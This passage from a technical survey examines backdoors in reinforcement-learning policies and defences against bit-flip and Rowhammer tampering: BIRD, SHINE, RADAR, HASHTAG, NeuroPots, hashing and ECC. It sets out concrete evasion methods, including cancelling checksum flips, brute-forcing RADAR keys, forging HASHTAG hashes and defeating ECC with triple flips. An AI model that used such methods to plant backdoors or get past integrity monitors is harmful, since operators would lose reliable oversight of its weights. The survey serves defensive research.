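The training record is much weaker when the official version is itself corrupt. Vyas and colleagues also cite CVE-2024-3094, the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils. A trusted maintainer put it into official releases, so everyone's hashes would have matched. Even then, once someone discovers the bad component, the laboratory can use the record to search for every policy trained with it.

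Training data is harder to record in reinforcement learning. An image classifier learns from a fixed dataset that the trainer can hash in advance, but an agent generates its data as it plays, so the record would have to include what the environment returned at each step. Storing one 84 × 84 screen for each of 20 million steps takes about 141 GB before compression, which is practical. If the environment runs on a separate machine and signs its own log, an auditor can compare the log with the data the agent learned from. This comparison would reveal altered observations and rewards of the kind TrojDRL uses, but an attacker who also controls the environment could make the log match the altered data.

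Repeating the training run would not show that the reference weights are free of a backdoor either. GPU computations often differ slightly from run to run, so the hashes of the final weights may not match. If they did, the match would confirm only that the recorded recipe produces these weights, and a corrupted recipe would reproduce the same backdoor.

Signed records therefore make the reference value easier to trust but don't guarantee it is sound. They let people inspect code and logs instead of 1.69 million weights that nobody can read.

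### Looking for the backdoor in the agent's behaviour

Another way to check the reference is to test the policy for a backdoor before signing it. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this in three stages, using the policy, its critic and a clean copy of the environment.

BIRD first tries to reconstruct the trigger. A training-time attack rewards the agent for obeying the trigger, so the critic learns to expect a high return whenever the trigger appears. BIRD searches for a small, compact change to the screen, Δ, that raises the critic's estimate as far as possible. It then plays the game with and without this change and computes

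φ = (R_Δ − R) / R_max

where R_Δ and R are the average returns with and without Δ, and R_max is the largest possible difference in return. A clean agent should score near zero or above. BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. In Pong, a fall from 21 to −21 gives −42/42 = −1.

To remove the backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to Δ and retrains the whole policy with Δ on some of the screens. A penalty keeps the policy's actions on clean screens close to the original ones.

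BIRD works well against TrojDRL. In Space Invaders, it raised the average return with the real trigger from 19 to 543, while the clean return fell from 610 to 529. Ordinary retraining in a clean environment left the return with the trigger at 21. Chen and colleagues tested detection on groups of five clean and five backdoored policies. In Qbert, the F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was 0.909. This corresponds to finding all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagging one clean policy.

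SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, uses recorded episodes to identify the steps that mattered most to the outcome. It looks for the part of the screen that distinguishes those steps, treats it as the trigger, and retrains the agent to perform well when the trigger is present. SHINE needs a lot of context. When *PolicyGuard* (2026) compared it with other methods, it collected every step of whole episodes before making predictions.

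Vyas applied both defences to InfrectroRL and to a saved copy of the policy after the simulated InfRLhammer attack, with TrojDRL for comparison. These are the mean returns afterwards, evidently with the trigger present:

| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| SHINE | InfRLhammer | −20.7 | 35.0 | 142.0 |
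| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 213.5 |
| BIRD | InfRLhammer | −19.3 | 18.9 | 262.5 |

Both defences restored the TrojDRL agents and failed on the other two attacks. The thesis gives no returns from before the defences, so the size of any recovery is unclear. Its text also disagrees with its tables. For InfrectroRL in Space Invaders after SHINE, the text gives 40 where the table gives 190, and it repeats the 40 for InfRLhammer. The paper by Vyas and colleagues gives 263.5 where the thesis gives 213.5. Still, a clean agent scores about 600 in Space Invaders, and all the conflicting figures are below half of that.

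Vyas attributes the defences' failure to their reliance on traces of poisoned training, and how BIRD works supports this explanation for InfrectroRL. The attacker edits the policy after training, so the critic never learned to associate the trigger with reward, and a search guided by the critic isn't steered toward it. Retraining doesn't help much if the search fails, because training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, and the gradient is zero for a neuron that stays inactive. InfrectroRL's hidden path is inactive on every screen without the real trigger, so retraining on other screens leaves it intact.

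BIRD's threshold can also be too strict. InfrectroRL cut the return in Space Invaders by 73%, so even a perfectly reconstructed trigger would lower φ only to about −0.73, and BIRD would not flag the policy. But Chen and colleagues recommend a different threshold for agents that play below their best.

Checking the trainer's signature therefore complements BIRD, because it detects InfrectroRL, which BIRD misses, and BIRD detects TrojDRL, which the signature check misses. TrojanentRL may escape both. Vyas and colleagues argue that it survives any defence based on retraining, because an operator who retrains with the same corrupted buffer reinstalls the backdoor. They did not test this, and the argument does not hold if the operator retrains with a clean copy of the library. Other recent defences, including *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026), act while the agent is running.

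### New reference values for agents that keep learning

A fixed reference value suits a policy whose weights never change. If an agent continues to learn after deployment, each update changes the hash, so the check can no longer distinguish learning from tampering.

If the device computes a new reference after every update, it must verify the weights against the old reference immediately before the update. Otherwise, if an attacker flips a bit between two updates, the next reference will include the flip, and every later check will accept it. The device must then compute the update and the new hash in a protected environment, or on a separate training machine, before any other software can modify the result.

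Each renewal can take the form of a signed certificate:

Cₜ = Sign( t, H(Wₜ), H(Wₜ₋₁), H(Dₜ) )

Here t is the version number, Wₜ are the new weights, Wₜ₋₁ the previous ones, and Dₜ the data used for the update. The version number lets the device reject an older policy that an attacker tries to reinstall. The hash of the previous weights links the certificates into a chain back to the original trainer, and the hash of the data lets an auditor confirm later which experience went into the update. The same format works when an operator downloads a signed policy and fine-tunes it.

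The training system, or a person who reviews the test results, should hold the signing key. If the machine that runs the agent held it, an attacker who took over that machine could approve any weights.

How often to renew the reference value depends on how much computation testing takes, because hashing takes almost none. A common PPO setup for Atari updates the policy every 1,024 steps, or about 19,500 times in a run of 20 million steps. Hashing the example policy after each update would take less than five minutes in total. Vyas's test of 150 episodes, at roughly 1,000 steps each, uses about 150,000 steps, nearly 150 times as many as each update. Testing and signing once per million training steps would be more reasonable, adding about 15% to the number of steps.

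Between renewals, the agent acts with the last signed policy while a second copy learns. A single Atari agent running at normal speed takes about 18.5 hours to complete a million steps, which may be too slow for a robot that must adapt to a worn joint or a new load.

Such a robot could keep most of the policy fixed and let only the output layers learn. In the example network, the three convolutional layers and the fully connected layer contain 99.8% of the parameters and could keep a permanent reference value. Only the 3,591 parameters in the actor and critic would change. An InfrectroRL edit would still fail the check, because all but six of its roughly 4,490 changes lie in the fixed layers. However, the agent could learn new responses only to what it already recognises.

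Continued learning also makes training-time attacks possible again. An attacker who can place a trigger in the agent's surroundings and influence its rewards could teach it a backdoor through ordinary updates, and each certificate would still be technically correct. BIRD is better suited to this case than to InfrectroRL, because the critic learns from the same poisoned rewards. An operator could run BIRD on each new version before signing it.

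## Checksums and hashes computed while the policy runs

To find a bit flip that happens after loading, the machine has to keep checking the weights while the policy runs. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published four schemes designed to do this with low overhead while a neural network runs: RADAR, HASHTAG, weight encoding and NeuroPots. The researchers tuned these schemes to classifiers with 8-bit integer weights, and mostly to attacks that severely reduce accuracy, so their high detection rates may not carry over to backdoors in policies.

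### RADAR's two-bit checksum

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) is designed to stop progressive bit search, an attack that uses the network's gradients to find the bit whose flip does the most harm, flips it, and repeats. In 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each on ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight. On ResNet-18, a larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, 913 of 1,000 did. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 steps, so RADAR looks for jumps of that size.

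The processor runs the following calculation on each layer as it fetches the weights from DRAM.

1. It deals the layer's weights into groups of G, taking weights that lie a fixed distance apart, so that neighbours end up in different groups. This is interleaving.
2. It steps through a secret 16-bit key, a different one for each layer, and negates a weight wherever the key has a 0.
3. It adds up the weights in each group, which gives a sum M.
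4. It keeps two bits of the sum: S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.
5. It compares them with two reference bits in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot reach.
6. If they differ, it sets every weight in the group to zero.

A single top-bit flip changes M by 128 and always inverts S_B. Two flips that shift M in the same direction change it by 256, which inverts S_A but not S_B. If they shift M in opposite directions, they cancel out and M is unchanged.

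Most weights in a trained classifier are small, so setting a whole group to zero changes most of them only slightly. The attack typically turns one of these small weights into a number near 127 or −128, and zero is much closer to the original weight than the corrupted value is.

### Two flips that cancel, in eight weights

In this example, eight 8-bit weights, w₁ to w₈, have the values 5, −12, 20, −3, 7, −30, −14 and 9. An attacker flips the top bits of w₁ and w₂, which turns 5 into −123 and −12 into 116. If w₁ to w₄ form a group, their sum is 10 both before and after the flips.

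The table shows the results for other keys, groupings and targets. "Neighbours" means that w₁ to w₄ form one group. "Interleaved" means that the odd-numbered weights form one group and the even-numbered ones another. The two bits are S_A and S_B.

| Flipped | Grouping | Key negates | Sum | Two bits | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | Neighbours | nothing | 10 → 10 | 00 → 00 | No |
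| w₁ and w₂ | Neighbours | w₂ | 34 → −222 | 00 → 10 | Yes |
| w₁ and w₂ | Neighbours | w₃ | −30 → −30 | 11 → 11 | No |
| w₁ and w₃ | Neighbours | nothing | 10 → −246 | 00 → 10 | Yes |
| w₁ and w₃ | Neighbours | w₃ | −30 → −30 | 11 → 11 | No |
| w₁ and w₂ | Interleaved | nothing | 18 → −110 and −36 → 92 | 00 → 11 and 11 → 00 | Yes, twice |
| w₁ and w₇ | Interleaved | nothing | 18 → 18 | 00 → 00 | No |

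The key exposes the pair w₁ and w₂ only if it negates one of them and leaves the other alone. It can also hide flips that a plain sum would catch. For example, the flips in w₁ and w₃ both go from 0 to 1, so they add up in a plain sum, but they cancel if the key negates w₃ but not w₁. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in the same group cancel half the time, whatever their directions. The key therefore stops the attacker from knowing which pairs will escape, but it doesn't reduce the number that do.

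Interleaving helps more, because two flips in different groups cannot cancel. If the example Atari policy used 8-bit weights, the connections of its fully connected layer would form 3,136 groups of 512. Two flips at random positions would then share a group about once in 3,136 attempts and escape detection about once in 6,272. An attacker can still defeat interleaving by working out which weights share a group, as with w₁ and w₇ above.

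Li and colleagues also measured how often RADAR misses an attack entirely. In each of a million trials, they made ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights. RADAR missed about one attack in 100,000 with groups of 32 weights, and about one in a million with groups of 16.

### What RADAR recovered, and at what price

Ten bit flips chosen by progressive bit search cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average. Setting the flagged groups of weights to zero restored accuracy to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.33% with groups of 128. The recovered accuracy given in the paper's abstract is above 69%, but none of its reported settings reaches that level. On ResNet-20, accuracy fell from 90.15% to 18.01% and recovered to 81.07% with groups of eight.

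The reference bits took up 5.6 kB for ResNet-18 and 8.2 kB for ResNet-20. On a simulated ARM processor, RADAR added 1.83% to the time per image for ResNet-18 and 5.27% for ResNet-20. The abstract's figure of less than 1% is for ResNet-18 without interleaving.

Zeroing may suit a policy less well. The actor layer in the example network, which turns features into action scores, has 3,072 weights in six groups of 512, so one alarm there would zero a sixth of them. Groups of eight would limit the loss to 0.3% of the layer but increase the reference bits for the whole policy from 0.8 kB to 53 kB. Li and colleagues measured recovery only by classification accuracy, not by an agent's return.

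### HASHTAG hashes a few layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, replaced the sum with a Pearson hash, which produces a single byte for a whole layer. It processes the layer's bytes x₁, x₂ and so on, one at a time:

hₙ = T(hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ)

T is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, and ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Different inputs to T always give different outputs, so a change in one byte always changes the final hash. If two or more bytes change, a later change can cancel the effect of the earlier ones, which happens by chance with probability 1/256. An attack that changes several bytes in each of k hashed layers therefore goes undetected with probability (1/256)ᵏ, although the paper calls this expression a lower bound on detection. The device reads the weights in a secret order to stop an attacker from computing the hash.

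HASHTAG saves time by skipping most layers. It scores each weight p by

S(p) ∝ (p · ∂L/∂p)²

where L is the network's loss. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight's sign were reversed. The layers whose five highest-scoring weights have the largest average get a hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers, and hashing between one and five layers was enough to catch every run. MobileNetV2, with 53 layers, needed five; with three, HASHTAG caught 96.2% of the runs.

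HASHTAG was reported to be 175 times faster than RADAR on ResNet-20, but this ratio compares percentage overheads on inferences of very different lengths. HASHTAG added 0.03%, or 0.2 milliseconds, to a 662-millisecond inference on a real ARM chip. RADAR added 5.27%, or 3.5 milliseconds, to a 66-millisecond inference in simulation. The absolute overheads therefore differ by a factor of about 18. HASHTAG also hashed only eight of the network's 20 layers, while RADAR checked them all.

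### Weight encoding and NeuroPots

*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020) also checks only sensitive weights, and relies on the attacker's flips being close together. The method multiplies the chosen weights by a matrix and turns the results into a short code. Unlike RADAR, it is designed to distinguish malicious flips from harmless random ones.

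This aim makes false alarm rates hard to compare. Javaheripi and Koushanfar list rates of 4% to 12% for weight encoding and zero for HASHTAG. Since unchanged weights always produce the same code, the false alarms probably come from networks with harmless bit flips, which would also trigger HASHTAG. Coverage is a more serious problem. Tol and colleagues estimated that encoding every weight of ResNet-34, a classifier with 21.8 million weights, would take 834 seconds and 375 MB.

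Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, tried to lure the attacker to the weights they were checking. The defender picks a few "honey neurons", multiplies each one's output o by a factor γ, and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. The next layer receives what it did before, apart from rounding:

(w/γ) × (γo) = wo

When a honey neuron's output o is scaled by γ, a bit flip that changes one of its stored outgoing weights by Δw shifts the next layer's input by γoΔw instead of oΔw. With γ = 2, the shift and the gradient both double, so an attacker who searches by gradient is more likely to choose these weights. The device adds up the honey neurons' outgoing weights, one filter at a time, and replaces any altered filter with a clean copy from protected memory. It can compute the sums with its ordinary multiplication hardware by feeding in ones at the honey neurons and zeros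 everywhere else.

Liu and colleagues tested six networks, five for images and one for speech. NeuroPots detected every run of three standard bit-flip attacks and of four variants designed to avoid honey neurons. It restored accuracy to within three percentage points of the original in 85% to 90% of the standard attacks and 75% to 82% of the variants. The honey neurons lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.9 points.

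### Hashing every bit

The alternative is to hash all the weights with an ordinary cryptographic function such as SHA-256, which covers every layer and any number format. This method uses no secret key or secret ordering, so the defender has to protect only the reference hash and the comparison.

SHA-256 takes 13.5 milliseconds to hash the example policy, and a Pearson hash would not necessarily be faster. Each Pearson table lookup depends on the result of the previous one, and at about six clock cycles per byte, a 3 GHz core hashes 500 MB per second, the same rate assumed earlier for SHA-256. HASHTAG is fast mainly because it hashes so little data. At this rate, a full SHA-256 pass over a robot model with seven billion 16-bit weights would take 28 seconds, which is a much stronger reason to skip layers.

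Li and colleagues compared RADAR with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard code for finding accidental errors. On ResNet-18, the CRC added 0.317 seconds per image and needed 36.4 kB of storage, while RADAR added 0.060 seconds and needed 5.6 kB. A CRC uses no secret, so an attacker who knows the formula can choose bit flips that leave the CRC unchanged.

The table gives published figures for ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights and a calculation for SHA-256 on the example policy. The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide.

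| Scheme | What it checks | Storage | Added time | False alarms | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All weights, mainly their top bits | 8.2 kB | 5.27% | 0% | Sets the group to zero |
| HASHTAG | Every bit of the two most sensitive layers | 0.5 kB | 0.01% | 0% | None; the user reloads the model |
| Weight encoding | The most sensitive weights | 47 kB | No comparable figure | 12% | None |
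| NeuroPots | Outgoing weights of 2.8% of neurons | 3.7 kB | 9.7% | Not reported | Restores a clean copy |
| SHA-256, example policy | Every bit | 32 bytes | 13.5 ms per pass | 0% | None |

### Sensitive weights are the wrong place to look for a backdoor

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, argue that integrity checks can catch backdoors as well as destructive attacks, because both alter the weights. This is true of a hash that covers every bit, but much less certain for schemes that check only some of the bits. The tests of RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots included no backdoor with a trigger. One of the attacks in the NeuroPots tests made a network confuse one chosen class with another without affecting the other classes, which is closer to a backdoor than a general loss of accuracy is.

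Wang and colleagues give an example of another kind of defence that made a backdoor attack, TBT, easier. Restricting weights to −1 and +1 makes it much harder to ruin a classifier's accuracy with bit flips, but TBT needed only 50 flips on a classifier protected this way, instead of 206.

HASHTAG and weight encoding have a similar problem. They select what to check by its effect on clean inputs, but an attacker prefers weights that have little effect on those inputs. InfrectroRL's hidden path is an extreme case because the weights leading into its silent neurons have zero gradient on clean screens, so their HASHTAG scores are also zero.

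In a small policy, HASHTAG can check every layer that affects the agent's actions. The example network has only five such layers, and their tables and hashes would take up 1,285 bytes. If an attacker wrote the InfrectroRL edit into memory, several bytes would change in each of the five layers, and the probability that all five hashes would still match is about one in a trillion. A large model has many more layers, and a scheme that skips most of them could easily miss the two that FlipVLA alters.

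NeuroPots depends on the attacker changing the honey weights it plants as bait. If 1% of the weights are honey weights and the attacker flips bits without regard to them, ten flips have a 10% chance of hitting at least one, and sixty flips have a 45% chance. InfrectroRL would be easier to detect than these odds suggest, because it replaces every weight leading into the neurons it takes over, including the weights from any honey neuron in the previous layer. The checksums for that honey neuron would therefore probably change.

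### Small changes to integer weights

RADAR can detect some bit flips below the top bit of a weight. It adds up whole weights and keeps two high bits of the sum, so a smaller change still registers if it carries the sum past a multiple of 128. Tol and colleagues describe RADAR as a checksum of the top bits, which isn't quite right. They argue that their backdoor attack could bypass RADAR by avoiding those bits, but they did not test this.

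If the sum is equally likely to fall anywhere between two such multiples, a flip worth v steps inverts S_B with probability v/128. This probability is 50% for the second-highest bit, 25% for the next, and under 1% for the lowest. But an attack consists of several flips, and one alarm is enough to detect it. If ten flips hit second-highest bits in ten different groups, all ten go undetected in about 1 in 1,000 attacks. If they hit fourth-highest bits, worth 16 steps each, all ten go undetected 26% of the time.

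Flipping a weight's second-highest bit also does less damage than flipping its top bit, so the attacker needs more flips. Li and colleagues found that ruining ResNet-20 took about 30 flips of second-highest bits, compared with ten of top bits. RADAR would almost certainly detect at least one of the 30, but it would zero only about half of the affected groups, leaving much of the damage. Li and colleagues recommend a third check bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, which catches any single flip of a second-highest bit.

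Tol and colleagues estimate that protecting all eight bits would slow ResNet-20 by 40%, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of bits. This estimate looks too high, because the device has already computed the full sum, and keeping more of it takes more storage but hardly any extra time. Keeping nine bits (M mod 512) detects any single-bit flip in a group, as well as everything the original two bits detect. For ResNet-18, the reference values would grow from 5.6 kB to about 25 kB.

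In *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, Hosseini, Liu and colleagues also protect only the most significant bits of each weight. Checking fewer bits is reasonable against attacks that wreck accuracy, but it leaves a gap if the attacker can create a backdoor through smaller changes to the weights.

Real memory helps the defender because hammering it changed at least 201 bits in the ROBBIN experiments. Some of those would very probably be top bits, and an attacker would struggle to hide all of them from RADAR.

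### Floating-point weights

Most trained policies, including the example network, use floating-point weights, and RADAR's rule does not carry over well to them. One could treat each 32-bit weight as four separate bytes and add those up. The top byte then holds the sign and the seven highest exponent bits. RADAR always catches a single flip of the sign bit, but it misses half of the flips in the highest exponent bit, which change the byte's value by only 64. The detection rate keeps falling for the lower exponent bits in that byte, reaching 0.8% for the last one. The lowest exponent bit is the top bit of the next byte, so RADAR always catches a single flip there.

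This pattern is poorly suited to catching an attack like OneFlip, which flips a single exponent bit. Keeping nine bits of the sum makes any single flip detectable.

Adding the weights as real numbers, as a NeuroPots-style checksum would do, causes two other problems. A sum near 100 in 32-bit arithmetic has steps of about 0.0000076, while the lowest bit of a weight near 0.02 is worth about 0.000000002, so a change to that bit is lost in rounding. A GPU may also add the weights in a different order from run to run and get slightly different totals, which would set off false alarms. Treating the stored bits as integers avoids both problems, as do Pearson hashes and SHA-256, which work on bytes.

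How well a monitor detects a bit flip can depend on the bit's position, even if the monitor never reads the weights. *BARE-AI* (2026), which uses a chip's performance counters to look for bit flips, reports clear differences in detection between groups of floating-point bits.

### Blocks in the wrong place

With interleaving, a sum over each group of weights should catch InfRLhammer's misdirected blocks. The attack replaces one block with another, so the policy reads different weights. Interleaving would spread a block of 128 weights over as many as 128 groups, and the chance that every group's sum still matched would be negligible. A sum can still miss a change of order within a group. If two weights swap places and the key treats both positions alike, the total stays the same.

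RADAR adds up the values that the processor has just fetched for the policy's calculation, so it reads through the same page table as the policy. A separate hashing program might use a different page table.

### An attacker who knows the scheme

Li and colleagues tested RADAR against an attacker who knows it is running but doesn't know the key or how the weights are interleaved. This attacker adds ten bit flips to the usual ten, each chosen to cancel one of the original flips in the checksum. Detection on ResNet-20 dropped sharply when the weights were not interleaved, but interleaving kept it close to the level for the ordinary attack.

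However, each layer has only 65,536 possible keys, so an attacker who knows the weights and can read the reference bits could test them all. Each group's two bits would rule out roughly half or more of the wrong keys, so a few dozen groups would leave only one candidate. RADAR's safety therefore depends on nobody being able to read the on-chip memory. An attacker might also guess the interleaving distance, a single number that Li and colleagues set by the group size in all their experiments.

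A random rearrangement is harder to guess than a fixed distance. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to shuffle weights among the blocks of an error-correcting code. They applied the same 500 flips from progressive bit search with and without the shuffle, in six settings. Without the shuffle, neighbouring weights shared a block, and 9 to 49 blocks received more flips than the code could repair. With the shuffle, that number fell to zero in five of the six settings. RADAR could use the same shuffle, although nobody seems to have tested the combination.

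HASHTAG is easy to fool once its secrets are out. An attacker who knows the table and the reading order can change any weights and then repair the hash with one more byte:

x̃ₙ = xₙ ⊕ hₙ₋₁ ⊕ h̃ₙ₋₁

Here hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the original bytes up to that point, and h̃ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the altered ones. Javaheripi and Koushanfar recommend keeping the secrets on the chip, but argue that they would be safe from Rowhammer even in DRAM, because they take up less than 5 kB and are hard to hit. That was a fair argument in 2021, but an attacker with the memory access that *GPUBreach* describes can read the secrets.

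An attacker can also avoid the hashed layers. The HASHTAG paper assumes an attacker who knows which layers these are, but it tests the standard attack, which does not try to avoid them. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that avoiding them may be feasible. When they attacked ResNet-20 three times with different data, no layer had a bit flipped in all three attacks.

The same group studied an attacker who knows the position of every honey neuron and so bypasses NeuroPots completely. They responded by making some ordinary neurons less sensitive, which leaves the attacker with only weak targets. With this addition, ruining ResNet-20 took up to 243 flips instead of 14. NeuroPots may also fail against attackers who don't use gradients, because it uses large gradients as bait. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that picks harmful sign bits without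 any data and reports that it fully or largely bypassed a range of existing defences. A checksum could still detect this attack, since RADAR catches any sign flip that is alone in its group.

### The program that does the checking

Wang and colleagues object that integrity checks need a trusted process to watch the model continuously, which takes time, and that many ordinary devices have no such process. The objection applies to SHA-256 as much as to RADAR, because a better hash doesn't help if an attacker can alter the checking program or its result.

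The overhead of a check depends on where it runs. Rahaman and colleagues designed a small circuit that checks weights on their way into the processor. In their hardware design, it added 0.41% to the chip's area and did not delay the processor. An operator cannot add such a circuit to a GPU that is already in use, so most existing systems have to run the check in software.

Developers often compile a network into a standalone program so that it runs faster, for instance on a robot. *BitShield: Defending Against Bit Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* (2025) reports that defences built for networks in frameworks such as PyTorch cannot protect these compiled programs, because the programs contain new targets for attackers. A flipped bit in an instruction can change what the network computes while every weight still matches its reference value. An operator who runs a compiled policy should therefore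 hash its machine code as well as its weights.

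## Error-correcting codes in memory and inside the weights

Most software checks on the weights can detect a flipped bit but cannot recover the correct value. RADAR, for example, sets the whole group of weights containing the error to zero. An error-correcting code (ECC) can restore the original bit. Servers and some GPUs run such a code in hardware on every memory read, so an attacker has no checking program to alter. A newer approach, tested on image classifiers and language models, stores the code's extra bits in the weights themselves.

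### One flip repaired, two detected

The usual memory code corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, which engineers abbreviate to SECDED. It adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. To locate a flipped bit, r check bits must have a different pattern for each of the 64 + r positions, plus one for "no error":

2ʳ ≥ 64 + r + 1

Six check bits give 64 patterns, too few for 71 cases. Seven give 128, enough for 72 cases. The eighth bit records whether the word contains an odd or even number of ones, which distinguishes one flip from two.

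In the textbook version, the Hamming code, positions run from 1 to 71 and the check bits occupy positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each check bit covers the positions whose binary form includes its number. Position 37 is 32 + 4 + 1, so if only that bit flips, checks 32, 4 and 1 fail, and adding their numbers gives 37. If several bits flip, the same sum gives the XOR of the flipped positions (the ⊕ in HASHTAG's hash).

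| Flipped positions | Failed checks add up to | Odd/even bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | Wrong | The controller flips bit 37 back |
| 37 and 50 | 23 | Right | The controller reports an error it cannot repair |
| 37, 50 and 12 | 27 | Wrong | The controller flips bit 27, which was correct |
| 37, 50, 12 and 27 | 0 | Right | The controller accepts the word |

Three flipped bits can look exactly like one flipped bit somewhere else. When the controller tries to correct that one bit, it adds a fourth error, and the resulting word passes every check. Some sets of three flips point to a position above 71, which does not exist, so the controller can report these errors.

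The memory controller computes new check bits whenever a program writes to memory. ECC therefore catches changes that occur in the memory cells but not changes made through an ordinary write. An InfrectroRL policy gets valid check bits as it loads, and so does any weight that an attacker writes after taking control of the page tables.

FlipVLA would have more trouble, because eight of its 68 flips are in a single 16-bit weight and so in a single ECC word. Since eight is even, the controller would report an uncorrectable error unless their positions happened to cancel. InfRLhammer needs flips in the page table, which ECC also protects. The controller would correct a redirection that takes one flip, but most need several in the same table entry, which would usually cause an error report or a wrong repair.

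### Codes in the chip and codes in the controller

Some memory chips run the error-correcting code internally, which is called on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues report in *GPUHammer* that it is active by default in NVIDIA's A100, H100, B100 and RTX 5090. On-die ECC repairs single flips before the data leave the chip, so it can stop an attack but also hide it from the operator. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100 but could not tell whether its memory was more resistant, had a better countermeasure, or was repairing the flips internally.

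The other kind of ECC runs in the memory controller on the processor's side. The check bits travel with the data, so the code also catches accidental errors on the bus. Neither kind uses a secret key, so someone who can alter data on the bus can compute valid check bits for the altered weights.

### NVIDIA's advice and its cost

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by recommending controller ECC, which it calls system-level ECC. Nussbacher (2025), in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, reposted a news report that dates the advice to 9 July 2025. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families that the advice covers, from Volta to Blackwell. They include Jetson, a line of small computers for robots and other devices.

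Lin and colleagues found that ECC on an A6000 reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and took up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. This would matter little to the example Atari policy, because its check bits would need only about 0.4 MB and the agent has 67 milliseconds for each decision. A robot model with seven billion 16-bit weights would be more sensitive to the loss of bandwidth, because it has to read 14 GB each time it runs.

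Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that GPUs with GDDR6 memory leave ECC off by default because of this overhead. Cloud tenants may not be able to turn it on, as the provider of three GPU models in a later Rowhammer study offered no way to do so. Many consumer graphics cards and small embedded boards lack the setting, and an operator should check the exact Jetson module instead of relying on the family name.

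### Rowhammer attacks that defeat ECC

Attackers had already defeated SECDED in DDR3 and DDR4 server memory, and on-die ECC in DDR5, before anyone did so on a GPU. Earlier GPU attacks produced so few flips that two almost never landed in the same word. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more by hammering the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in countermeasure. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, whereas GPUHammer had produced 16.

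Chance alone explains most of what followed. If N flips fall at random into W words, the number of words with two flips is about

N² / 2W

On the most vulnerable card, an A5000, the tested memory had about 94,400 flips in 16.8 million 16-byte words. The formula gives 266 double flips, and Lin and colleagues counted 306. The number of double flips grows with the square of N, so an attack with 500 times as many flips causes 250,000 times as many double flips. At GDDRHammer's rate of 758 flips per gigabyte, the formula gives only 0.2 double flips for a whole 48 GB card.

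Across the four cards, the count was 387 double flips and two triple flips. These come from the tests with ECC off, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) describes them as results with ECC on. The count depends on a guess that NVIDIA's code uses one check byte for every 16 data bytes. By the rule above, 128 data bits need eight check bits to locate an error and a ninth to recognise a double flip, one more than a byte holds. The real code must therefore use larger words or miss some double flips.

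With ECC switched on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Such an error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU, and a reset can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. If the GPU runs a policy that controls a machine, the shutdown may itself be dangerous.

The GPU doesn't stop immediately when it detects the error, so programs can still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues used this delay, as well as triple bit flips that the controller repaired wrongly, to corrupt page tables and take over the host computer with ECC on.

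For a small policy, the page tables are a more realistic target than the weights. An attacker who controls the page tables can write the weights directly. If an attacker could hammer every row that holds the example policy, at the A5000's rate, about 2,370 bits would flip, and ECC would repair nearly all of them. About seven words would have two flips and trigger an error, and the chance that any word would have three flips is about 1 in 80, so hammering the weights has almost no chance of planting a backdoor.

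NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computers, relays NVIDIA's advice to keep ECC on but not to treat it as a complete defence. Operators should also use an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, and monitor the GPU's error counts. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack before it does any damage. But programs without special privileges can read the same counts, so an attacker could use them to find weak cells without crashing the GPU.

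The Next Web reports that a full fix requires new hardware, such as memory with a stronger code. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, an earlier paper by NVIDIA researchers, used neutron beams to cause errors and proposed codes that cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. These codes rely on how radiation errors cluster. An attacker's bit flips need not cluster in the same way, so the improvement against Rowhammer could be much smaller.

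### SANAI hides the check bits in the weights

SANAI, Rahaman and colleagues' scheme for shuffling weights with a secret key, needs no ECC memory or extra storage. It works on networks with integer weights, usually 8-bit, and prepares them as follows.

1. It flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. For language models under attack, it uses gradients instead.
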